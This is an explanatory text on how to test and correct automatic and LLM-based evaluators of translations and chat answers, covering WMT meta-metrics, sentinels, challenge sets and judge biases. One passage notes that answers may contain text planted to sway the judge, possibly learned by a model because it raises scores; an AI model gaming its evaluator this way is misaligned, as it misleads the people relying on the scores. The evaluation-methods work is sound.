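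Closely matched models cause a different problem for SPA. Suppose people can barely separate three models, and the pairwise p-values are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. A judge that can't tell the models apart at all, and so has a p-value of 0.5 for every pair, gets an SPA of 0.93. The judge is right not to report a clear difference here, but the score doesn't show whether it could detect a real one. The company should therefore also report how many pairs people separated significantly and how many of those the judge got right, for example "SPA 0.86; people separated 9 of 15 pairs, and the judge agreed on 8 of the 9."

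It also helps to recalculate the judge's SPA with each model left out in turn. If SPA drops from 0.86 to 0.70 without one model, the result depends too much on that model. Thompson and colleagues ran a similar check by removing random sets of translation systems. The ranking of metrics changed under both SPA and pairwise accuracy, but it changed less under SPA.

Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how large a leaderboard gap must be for people to notice it. WMT's thresholds are probably based on more than 2,000 pairs of systems. A company that keeps the same judge, prompt and rating instructions can pool pairs from successive leaderboard rounds until it has enough. Until then, it can test whether a lead is statistically significant, but it needs human ratings of the two models to find out whether people would agree with the judge.

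## Measuring whether an evaluator ranks single outputs correctly

An evaluator that ranks whole systems well can still be wrong about many single outputs. A release filter judges one translation at a time, and a program that picks the best of eight candidate answers uses only their eight scores. For these uses, developers need a segment-level test, which measures how well the evaluator ranks single outputs. The result depends heavily on which outputs we compare and how we handle ties.

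### Which outputs to compare

Suppose people give three translations of an easy sentence 95, 90 and 85 points, and three translations of a hard sentence 50, 45 and 40. Evaluator P gives 90 to every translation of the easy sentence and 45 to every translation of the hard one, so its scores reflect difficulty but don't rank the translations of either sentence. Evaluator Q scores each set 90, 80 and 70, in the same order as people did, but its scores don't show which sentence is harder.

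| Evaluator | Pearson correlation, all six together | Pairs in the right order, same sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98 | 0 of 6 |
| Q | 0.18 | 6 of 6 |

If we pool all six translations, P looks nearly perfect, though it could never help anyone choose a translation. The same thing happens with real data. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 evaluators on WMT's 2024 English-to-German data, including a control that reads only the source sentence. With all outputs pooled, the control's correlation with the human scores was 0.262, which put it 13th, ahead of CometKiwi (0.229), YiSi-1 (0.202) and BLEU (0.149). When they calculated the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results, the control got 0.

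WMT therefore compares translations only when they share the same source, and calls this grouping by item. Lavie and colleagues credit the recommendation to *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella et al., 2024).

An evaluator's rank can change a lot depending on how the correlations are grouped. On Japanese-to-English data from 2023, Gao and colleagues ranked the trained metric MetricX-23-c 12th when they grouped by item, 22nd when they pooled everything, and 25th when they grouped by system, which means comparing each system's outputs for different sources. CometKiwi-XXL, a larger version of CometKiwi, came first all three times.

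Grouping by item suits anyone choosing between answers to the same question. It is less suitable for the translation company's release filter, because the filter applies one cut-off to every product description. Evaluator Q would be useless there, since it gives 90 both to a translation that people score 95 and to one they score 50. To test a filter, we have to compare outputs across sources. The source-only control evaluator is a useful baseline for this test, because a filter that hardly beats it is mostly detecting difficult texts.

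### Ties

People often give two translations the same score. Under MQM, for example, any two translations without errors get 0. An evaluator that calculates scores to six decimal places almost never produces an exact tie, so it will wrongly rank one translation above the other even when people scored them equally.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed giving credit for ties that the evaluator predicts correctly:

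accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs that both people and evaluator tie) / all pairs

An added step called tie calibration lets continuous evaluators predict ties. It counts two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. For each evaluator, it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Take one source with four translations.

| Translation | Human score (MQM) | Evaluator score |
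|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.81 |
| B | −1 | 0.80 |
| C | −5 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0.83 |

There are six pairs. With a threshold of 0, the evaluator orders five of them correctly but scores A above B, which people scored equally, so its accuracy is 5/6. With a threshold of 0.015, A and B become a tie and the accuracy is 6/6. With a threshold of 0.025, A and D, whose scores differ by 0.02, also become a tie. People preferred D, so the accuracy falls back to 5/6. Calibration would set the threshold to 0.015. On a real test set, the same threshold must apply to all the sources.

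Calibration also sets a floor that differs between datasets. With a high enough threshold every pair is a tie, so an evaluator can always get at least the share of pairs that people tied. The source-only control evaluator gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so its result equals this share, which was 0.429 for English to German in 2024. Other results on that dataset should therefore be compared with 0.429 rather than 0.5. BLEU and chrF both got 0.431, barely above the floor, and the winner got 0.542.

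Perrella and colleagues object that WMT's procedure favours evaluators with continuous scores. For example, suppose an LLM judge scores the same four translations in steps of five and gives A 80, B 75, C 60 and D 85, ranking them in the same order as the first evaluator. With a threshold of 0, the judge wrongly separates A and B. With a threshold of 5, it ties them but also ties A and D. No threshold gets it above 5/6, while the continuous evaluator reaches 6/6. Calibration can tie different scores but can't separate equal ones, so an evaluator with few distinct scores has less to gain from it.

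Calibration also has a practical problem, because it chooses the threshold using the test set's own human scores. The published accuracy is therefore a best case, like the F1 scores for catastrophic translations in the second section.

### Correlating the differences

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch proposed in September 2025, does without thresholds. Deutsch is also one of the inventors of tie calibration. For every pair of translations of the same source, we take the difference between the two human scores, d_h, and the difference between the two evaluator scores, d_e. We include each pair in both directions, A minus B and B minus A, so that the order in which we list the systems doesn't matter. PDP is the Pearson correlation between all the human differences and all the evaluator differences, over all sources at once. Because of the two directions, both sets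 of differences average zero, and the formula simplifies to

PDP = Σ d_h · d_e / √(Σ d_h² · Σ d_e²)

For the four translations above, the continuous evaluator gets 0.99 and the judge that scores in steps of five gets 0.97. The coarse scale no longer hurts the judge much, because a 5-point gap where people saw no difference is a small error compared with the gaps between translation C and the others.

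With only one source, PDP is the same as ordinary Pearson correlation. Its advantage is in how it combines several sources. Suppose every translation of one sentence is perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, and every translation of another is perfect except for one that is gibberish. If we average the two sentences' correlations, the comma counts as much as the gibberish. PDP puts all the differences on one scale, so the gibberish counts far more. Unlike a pooled correlation, it never compares translations of different sources, so the source-only control evaluator gets 0.

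There is no known true ranking of evaluators to check a meta-metric against, so Dilanni and Deutsch used indirect tests. One test used the control evaluator that reads only the translation and should therefore rank low. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th of 26 on the 2024 data, and PDP ranked it 16th. Another test treated additional rounds of human ratings from 2023 as evaluators. For English to German, PDP ranked two such rounds first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. The meta-metric may therefore explain some of the apparent superiority of automatic evaluators over people in the fourth section. But this test assumes that people are the better raters, so we can't then use PDP to prove that they are.

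Their most informative test checked which kinds of error detector each of the two meta-metrics ranks highly. For each category of MQM error, such as mistranslation or punctuation, they simulated an evaluator that detects that category perfectly and ignores all others. The figures are rank correlations across the categories.

| Property of the error category | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|
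| Number of errors | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Average penalty per error | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Total penalty | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Tie-calibrated accuracy favours evaluators that detect frequent errors, even trivial ones, because any difference in human scores, however small, determines which output in a pair should rank higher. PDP favours evaluators that detect serious errors. Either can be suitable, depending on the use. A publisher choosing among eight polished translations may care about small errors, while a hospital translating discharge letters cares mostly about serious ones.

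Dilanni and Deutsch also damaged the human scores in several ways and measured each meta-metric's drop on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as random scores). PDP dropped less than tie-calibrated accuracy when they added random noise or a bonus for one system, but more when they changed a single score to an extreme value. They consider this weakness less serious because outliers can be found and clipped. A small drop under noise may also be a drawback, because a meta-metric that hardly reacts to noise may hardly distinguish a good evaluator from a slightly noisier one.

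The sensitivity to outliers can decide which evaluator wins a comparison. In the first section, evaluator X identified the one terrible translation but reversed the order of the four decent ones, while Y ordered all ten pairs correctly. If the five translations have the same source, X wins under PDP, 0.84 to 0.63, and Y wins under tie-calibrated accuracy, 10/10 to 4/10. X would be better for filtering out bad translations, and Y for picking the best candidate.

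### The surprise of 2025

WMT still used tie-calibrated accuracy in 2025, and the results at the two levels are very different. The figures in the table are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Evaluator | Reads the reference | Ranking systems (SPA) | Single segments (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with references | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
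| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Source-only control | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 tied for first place at ranking systems but ranked 18th on single segments, far behind chrF. From 2022 to 2024, trained metrics had led. On the 2024 English-to-German data, MetaMetrics, MetricX-24 and XCOMET, all trained on human scores, took the first three places under tie-calibrated accuracy, and chrF came 22nd.

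Lavie and colleagues mention several possible causes. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult source texts. The segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, so each language pair had fewer of them. The task also covered more languages than before, and the quality of the translations varied more. But they don't test these explanations on the segment-level results, and they write that "further analysis is needed".

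The published figures suggest another cause, at least for the language models, which probably gave many translations the same score. A tie counts as wrong whenever people had a preference. The control evaluator's 0.193 means that people tied about 19 percent of pairs. An evaluator that ordered every pair at random would get half of the other 81 percent right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Eleven of the twelve language models that the organisers ran as judges scored below that, including Claude 4. Ties are a more likely explanation than the judge in second place at ranking systems being worse than chance at ordering single translations.

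A judge that often gives ties on single segments can still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A makes a serious error in 10 percent of segments and system B in 20 percent, independently of each other. A judge gives 50 points to a translation with a serious error and 90 to any other. The averages are 86 for A and 82 for B, and with enough segments this difference is clearly significant. But the judge gives both systems the same score on 74 percent of segments. Even if it orders the other 26 percent correctly and ties every pair that people tied, its segment-level accuracy is only 0.45.

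A coarse judge would also have earned much less credit for ties in 2025 than in 2024. In the 2024 English-to-German data, which consisted of single sentences rated with MQM, human raters gave both translations the same score in 43 percent of pairs. In 2025, most raters scored whole paragraphs from 0 to 100, so ties were less common.

This explanation is inferred from averages, and one figure doesn't fit it. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, below the 0.193 a judge would get by calling every pair a tie. Calibration should have made that impossible, so either some of its scores were missing or calibration didn't take full effect. WMT publishes the scores, so counting each judge's ties would settle the question.

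The results of GEMBA-v2 suggest that the problem isn't inherent to language models. GEMBA-v2 runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, but it uses a different prompting method and beat GPT-4.1 by 0.044 at the segment level. A developer can also get finer-grained scores from a judge by averaging several runs or by using probability-weighted scores, as Narayanan did.

Ties don't explain why chrF and YiSi-1 also beat the trained metrics, whose scores are continuous. That gap is much smaller, at 0.015 between chrF and COMET-22. References probably helped, because the six best evaluators on segments all used them. In the two language pairs without references, where chrF and YiSi-1 couldn't be used, TASER scored highest at 0.528, followed by the trained metric MetricX-25 at 0.514 and GEMBA-v2 at 0.512. GPT-4.1 scored 0.496.

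The organisers may also have helped the string metrics by using chrF to choose which inputs people would rate. Metrics that compare spelling can distinguish translations more easily when their spelling differs a lot.

Lavie and colleagues also publish an average of the two levels, in which YiSi-1 (0.674) is slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 (0.669). This average seems unlikely to be the right guide for any decision. The first column of results is more useful for comparing two systems, and the second for choosing between single translations. The two scales also start at different values.

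### The results of 2026

For the 2026 contest, WMT replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with a version of PDP. The table gives results for the contest's eight priority language pairs, taken from the findings as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*.

| Evaluator | Single segments (PDP) | Ranking systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | 0.733 | 0.918 |
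| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best language models now lead at both levels, by a wide margin on segments, so half of the 2025 surprise has disappeared. The other half partly remains, because chrF still beats xCOMET-XXL, a large trained metric whose family led the 2024 English-to-German ranking under PDP, and nearly ties COMET-22 on segments.

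We can't tell how much of the change is due to better models. PDP penalizes coarse scores less than tie-calibrated accuracy does, so GPT-4.1 might have done much better in 2025 under PDP. Recomputing the 2025 ranking with PDP would show whether this is the case.

The human scoring also changed, with raters using cESA and seeing three translations at once (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* calls the meta-metric "screen-based", presumably because it compares only translations shown on the same screen. That would make sense, because a cESA score depends slightly on the other translations shown with it.

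The references also differed, since they came from machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. This may have disadvantaged metrics that rely on references. Trained metrics faced a separate difficulty because, according to WMT, four of the eight priority language pairs, including English to Northern Sámi, were new to the contest. For a language without earlier ratings, a trained metric has to rely on what it learned from other languages.

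The range of translation quality probably affects PDP as well. chrF's PDP was 0.192 on the 2024 data and 0.601 in 2026, although chrF had not changed. Translations into languages like Northern Sámi can be very bad, and because PDP gives large differences the most weight, even a simple metric scores well by detecting the worst translations. PDP values from different years are therefore no more comparable than SPA values.

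*Hy-MT3* adds its own evaluator, TransRubric, which has a language model check the translation against a list of criteria, mark each error and give a score from 0 to 100. On the 2026 data it reached a PDP of 0.744 and an SPA of 0.920, for an average of 0.832. The official winner, which runs on the same Gemini model, averaged 0.830. The 0.002 gain from the list of criteria is far too small to matter without a significance test.

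The version of TransRubric tested on WMT's data differs from the one that scored translations elsewhere in *Hy-MT3*. For those translations, its developers at Tencent averaged the verdicts of two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, so the WMT result doesn't validate that pair of judges.

A second experiment tested whether TransRubric could pick the better of two translations. Ten annotators with degrees in English scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts, which gives 651 pairs. Translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. TransRubric agreed with the standard on which translation was better in 59.9 percent of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7 percent for the annotators. Three of the ten annotators did better than TransRubric, the best with 61.3 percent. The standard came from the annotators'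 own scores, so any bias would favour them. With 651 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, which is too large to rank TransRubric reliably among the better annotators.

Tencent's team also reports that TransRubric is more stable than people. Its scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points among the ten annotators. But the first figure compares a program with itself, while the second compares ten people with each other. A low standard deviation also doesn't show that the scores are correct, because an evaluator that gave 70 to every translation would have a standard deviation of 0.

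### Judges of other tasks

WMT has begun to collect similar evidence beyond translation. In 2025 it introduced a multilingual instruction task covering 30 languages and five kinds of problem: translation, linguistic reasoning, open-ended writing, summarising across languages, and judging other models' answers. The organisers scored the outputs both automatically and with human raters. They concluded that the human ratings expose limitations of automatic evaluation, and that results differ substantially between languages and kinds of problem. A judge that does well on English summaries therefore needs another test before it is used on Czech stories.

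Pooling is also more misleading in a collection like this. If most models write poor Maasai and good Czech, an evaluator that simply gives low scores to Maasai will correlate well with human ratings over the whole collection. Comparing only answers to the same prompt removes this advantage.

To see how the segment-level test works for a chat judge, we can return to the company that had people rate six models' answers to 200 prompts. Each prompt gives 15 pairs of answers, 3,000 in total. Suppose the counts look like this:

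| | People prefer one answer | People tie |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers one answer | 1,350, of which 1,150 agree | 150 |
| Judge ties | 1,050 | 450 |

Without calibration, the judge's accuracy is (1,150 + 450) / 3,000, or 0.53. Flipping a coin would get 0.40, since people tied 20 percent of pairs and a coin never predicts a tie. The judge's accuracy is low mainly because it ties half of all pairs. Where the judge and the people both have a preference, they agree 85 percent of the time. The company should therefore try to get finer scores out of this judge before looking for another. If the judge had tied hardly any pairs and still reached only 0.53, finer scores wouldn't help, because it would be getting the order wrong.

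## Checking an evaluator for shortcuts and blind spots

Even if the company gets finer scores out of its chat judge, and the judge's agreement with people rises to a respectable level, the judge may be relying on a shortcut. Fluent answers tend to be accurate too, so a judge that rewards only fluency will agree with people on most pairs but fail when a fluent, false answer is paired with a clumsy, accurate one. If such pairs make up 4 percent of the test, a judge that gets all of them wrong and 85 percent of the others right is still 82 percent accurate.

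Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that averages over large test sets give no insight into a metric's particular weaknesses. Finding those weaknesses takes separate checks. It makes sense to check the test set first, because a good result means little if an evaluator can do well on it without the necessary information.

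### Sentinels

WMT uses the name "sentinels" for the control evaluators mentioned in earlier sections, which read only the source or only the translation. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) describes three sentinels that differ only in their input. One receives only the source, one only the reference and one only the translation. Each adds layers to XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual network that COMET-22 is also based on, to turn its output into a score, and was trained on human ratings from WMT 2017 to 2022. The first two don't receive the translation they are scoring, so they can only learn patterns such as "sentences with many names get worse translations". The third can judge fluency but not whether the meaning is right.

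The table shows how some evaluators ranked on WMT's 2023 Chinese-to-English segments. Evaluators can share a rank, so the lowest rank is 24 in the first column and 14 in the second.

| Evaluator | All translations pooled | Same source only |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge built on GPT-4 | 7 | 1 |

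Every sentinel beat GEMBA-MQM when the test pooled all translations. When it compared only translations of the same source, GEMBA-MQM shared first place and two sentinels fell to the bottom. A high-ranking sentinel is therefore mainly evidence that the test is flawed.

Sentinels can also raise doubts about an evaluator. XCOMET-Ensemble's pooled scores correlated at 0.750 with the source-only sentinel's scores but only 0.650 with human scores. Some of this has harmless explanations. The two programs have a similar design and largely the same training data, and random error in the human scores lowers the second figure. Difficult sentences also get worse translations, so even a perfect evaluator would agree with the sentinel to some extent. But Perrella and colleagues suspect that the metric has partly learned the sentinel's shortcuts.

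In 2025 the translation-only sentinel scored 0.494 on single segments, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489, so GPT-4.1's segment-level result is no evidence that it compared the translations with their sources. But it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 ignored the sources either. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 at ranking systems and the sentinel scored 0.572, a gap that would be hard to explain if both measured only fluency. GPT-4.1 also probably lost credit on segments because of ties, while the sentinel's scores are continuous. CometKiwi's scores are continuous too, so ties don't explain its result. It takes the source as input, yet the sentinel scored higher both on segments (0.494 to 0.484) and at ranking systems (0.572 to 0.526).

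With a prompted judge, developers don't need to train a sentinel. They can delete the user's question from the prompt and have the same judge score the answers alone. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 72 percent of pairs with the question and on 70 percent without it. Either the judge ignores the question, or the better answer in most of these pairs can be identified without it. To find out which, developers can pair each answer with a different question from the test. If the judge gives these mismatched answers very low scores, it is using the question, and the test needs more pairs in which both answers are fluent but only one addresses the question.

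### Challenge sets

A challenge set collects cases that should expose one weakness. WMT organises the making and use of challenge sets as a contest in three rounds. In the breaking round, researchers submit examples they expect evaluators to get wrong. In the scoring round, the evaluators' developers score these examples, which in 2026 came with the rest of the test data (WMT). In the analysis round, the researchers who made the examples get the scores and study the failures.

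One of the four sets in 2025, GAMBIT+, tests for gender bias. According to Lavie and colleagues, its source texts are in English, Turkish and Finnish, and each mentions an occupation without revealing the person's gender. Each text comes with two translations, one masculine and one feminine, into a language that requires a choice of gender. For "The nurse is tired", the Italian versions could be "L'infermiere è stanco" for a man and "L'infermiera è stanca" for a woman. Neither is more correct, so an unbiased evaluator should give them nearly the same score. The set covers 33 language pairs, with more than 8,500 source texts for each.

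All ten evaluators in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions significantly differently. With so many texts, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The average normalised gap was below 4 percent for Polycand and Polyic, which are relatives of COMET, and over 70 percent for rankedCOMET. It was over 100 percent for UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to its words. RankedCOMET adjusts COMET-22's scores by rank, which can turn a small difference into a large one, so some of its gap may come from the scale. Most evaluators scored the masculine version higher overall but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. A translation system chosen with such an evaluator would probably reproduce the stereotype.

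Another set, *MSLC25*, checks how evaluators handle very bad translations, which are scarce in WMT's main data. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) trained a Japanese-to-Chinese system, saved copies of it during training, and had six of these copies translate the same news. The earliest copy produced repetitive nonsense, and later ones were mediocre. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the worst copies. UvA-MT scored the nonsense about as high as translations from the systems entered in the contest, perhaps because language models tend to assign high probability to repetition.

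Knowles and colleagues also gave evaluators some text with an empty source, as if a system had produced a translation from nothing. One LLM judge, mr7.2.1, gave all 40 examples a score of 0. Polycand-2 and UvA-MT gave longer texts higher scores, and some of those scores fell in the middle of the range for real translations. The experiment was small and covered one language pair, and BLEU and a brief manual check determined the order of the six copies. Still, nonsense clearly shouldn't score like a professional system's output, and a model early in training may produce a lot of nonsense.

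A third set, CoDrift, contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often give them high scores.

A challenge set can show that a weakness exists but not how often it matters, because its makers chose the cases for their difficulty. Passing one set is also weak evidence that a metric will pass another. For example, the Polycand metrics were among the least biased on GAMBIT+, but one of them gave a fairly good score to text without a source.

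### Rare but severe failures

The translation company's filter has to catch the occasional disaster in ordinary output. The second section compared a few evaluators on catastrophic translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. The full results contain a useful warning about F1. An evaluator that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of translations that are catastrophic, so

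F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every translation as catastrophic gives an F1 of 0.08 if 4 percent of them are, and 0.76 if 61 percent are. The table shows F1 in percent for translations from English, based on figures from Lavie and colleagues.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
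| Best evaluator | 84 | 67 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 16 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 80 | 54 | 32 | 13 | 41 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

The best evaluator's 74 percent for Serbian is more impressive than its 84 percent for Arabic. The source-only sentinel got 76 percent for Arabic without seeing the translations. Many other evaluators also got exactly 76, so that score probably comes from flagging every translation. If so, about 61 percent of the Arabic translations were catastrophic, largely because systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. In Serbian, fewer than 4 percent can have been catastrophic, so an evaluator could not reach 74 percent by flagging everything.

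A second person still did much better than any evaluator in the first three languages, where the typical disaster was the wrong language, dialect or script. These systems reached human raters because the automatic filter that chose them had flagged no major problem. The best evaluator differed by language. Polyic-3 led for Bhojpuri with 67 percent but scored only 33 percent for Serbian, where GPT-4.1 led.

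In the other three languages, the best evaluators matched or beat the second human rater, but this doesn't show that they are better than people at detecting catastrophic translations. For Russian, the second rater did no better than the source-only sentinel. The two raters therefore hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so the test can't show whether an evaluator is good at detecting them.

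A random sample usually contains too few rare failures to measure how many an evaluator catches. If 4 percent of translations are disasters, a random sample of 200 contains about eight. An evaluator that catches six of them has a recall of 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 97 percent. A company can collect known disasters from other sources to measure recall, and use the random sample to measure false alarms. It should then calculate precision using the rate of disasters in its own translations. An evaluator that catches 80 percent of disasters and wrongly flags 2 percent of good translations has a precision of 98 percent if half the test set is disasters, but only 17 percent if one translation in 200 is.

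### Order, length and self-preference

LLM judges have weaknesses of their own. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists biases towards answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers from models similar to the judge.

Developers measure order bias by running every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good and a judge compares 1,000 pairs of their answers. In 700 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and these verdicts split evenly between the models. In 220 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 80 whichever comes second, so 30 percent of the verdicts depend on the order. If the developers had always put model A first, A would have won 350 + 220 = 570 comparisons and looked clearly better.

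Running both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes this advantage but doubles the number of judge calls. Randomizing the order takes only one call per comparison and removes the advantage on average, though the verdicts stay noisy. Another model can also review several judges' verdicts and pick or write the final one, but Silva and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced order bias only modestly. Because the size of the bias depends on the judge and the prompt, each combination needs its own test.

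Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better, and a longer text gives a translator more chances to make mistakes. Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them as perfect or nearly perfect. Judges of chat answers tend to have the opposite bias and favour longer texts.

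A partial correlation estimates how much of the agreement between judge and people remains when length is held constant:

r = (r_HJ − r_HL · r_JL) / √((1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_JL²))

If judge and human scores correlate at 0.50, human scores and length at 0.30, and judge scores and length at 0.60, the partial correlation between judge and human scores, controlling for length, is 0.42. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) uses this measure as a robustness check. The judge's higher correlation with length also suggests that it responds to length more than people do. Developers can test this more directly by adding sentences to a good answer that repeat what it has already said. If the score goes up, the judge is rewarding padding. Comparing answers of similar length reduces the problem, as does instructing the judge to penalise repetition, provided the test confirms that the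 instruction works.

Self-preference shows up when two judges from different families score the same models. *Hy-MT3* contains such a comparison, though it was meant to rank translation models. TransRubric averages scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, while GEMBA uses a different prompt with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the five models that scored highest under both, all with reasoning switched on.

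| Translation model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.5 | 82.6 |

DeepSeek's model leads by 2 points when it provides half of the verdicts and comes fourth when it provides none. This is consistent with self-preference, but the prompts also differ, and there are no human scores to show which ranking is right. Qwen3.8-Max comes fifth in both rankings, although the other judge is an older Qwen model. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek's model trails Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.1-Pro under TransRubric, so any self-preference can't be overwhelming. Publishing the two judges' scores separately would help test for it.

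Human ratings can be used to measure self-preference, which is how much a judge favors its own answers. If people score a judge's answers 2 points below its rivals' and the judge scores them 4 points above, the self-preference is 6 points. The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to any of the models being evaluated. If that isn't possible, researchers can use a panel of judges and exclude each judge's judgments of itself and related models.

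An answer can also contain text meant to influence the judge instead of informing the reader. A person may have put it there, or a model may have learned during training that it raises the score. The prompt can instruct the judge to treat the answer only as material to assess, but this doesn't guarantee that the judge will do so. Comparing the scores with those from a different kind of evaluator helps, as does having people read some of the highest-scoring answers.

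### Repeated runs

Stable scores can be wrong, as the previous section noted for TransRubric. To measure how far stability and correctness can diverge, Tiwari had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Nine people also scored the answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
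| Average score minus human average, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The judges repeated themselves almost perfectly but agreed only weakly with people. Both judges are old models, and the answers they judged came from an instruction-tuned version of the tiny GPT-2, so stronger judges may do much better. The human scores are also unusual, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters. Regardless of these details, a model set to choose its most probable output every time will mostly give the same results, including the same mistakes.

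Where scores do vary, averaging can help. GEMBA-v2, the 2025 WMT entry, judges each segment ten times. In one example from *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025), a German translation turned a headline about paintings of land and water into something about a "water centre". Five runs deducted 6 points, three deducted 11, one 50 and one 55. The runs differed mainly in the severity they assigned, which changed the scores so much because the penalty is 25 points for a critical error and 5 for a major one.

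GEMBA-v2 first discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, which in this example removes the 55. It then sorts the rest from mildest to harshest and weights them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The mildest scores count most because language models often report errors that aren't there. The weighted average is 8.5 points, compared with 12.6 for a plain average of the same nine scores.

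On WMT's 2024 data, the combined score reached an average agreement of 0.728, compared with 0.716 to 0.723 for single runs. That is a small gain for ten times the computation, and some of it may come only from having fewer ties. Perrella and colleagues demonstrated this effect by adding tiny random noise to the scores of the original GEMBA-MQM. On simulated data in which human scores never tied, the noise raised GEMBA-MQM from second-to-last place to second. The advantage disappears when human scores tie often, as they did in 2024, but it could matter on data like those of 2025.

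Favouring mild verdicts is also risky for a filter, because a single run that notices a catastrophic translation has little effect on the result. This may have contributed to GEMBA-v2's poor results on such translations. A developer who wants to catch them could instead send a segment to a person whenever any run reports a critical error, and accept more false alarms.

A hosted judge can change over months, which repeated runs on one afternoon won't reveal. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 but found it unsuitable in May 2025, although the model name appeared to be the same. Only returning to an older, fixed version restored the original results. Teams that use a hosted judge should therefore fix the version where the provider allows it, and regularly rescore a set of outputs that people have already rated.

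## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect evaluator

We can use outputs that people have already rated to detect changes in the judge, and also to estimate how often it errs in each direction so that we can correct its results. If an LLM judge passes 70 percent of a chat model's answers, the true share of good answers may be higher or lower, because the judge wrongly passes some answers and wrongly rejects others.

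### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If a fraction θ of the answers is good, the observed pass rate combines good answers that the judge rightly passes with bad answers that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

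θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) derives it for evaluators of generated text.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 70 percent of system A's answers and 60 percent of system B's. The corrected pass rates are 71 and 57 percent. The true gap is 14 points instead of 10, because the judge's errors shrink every gap to 0.7 of its size.

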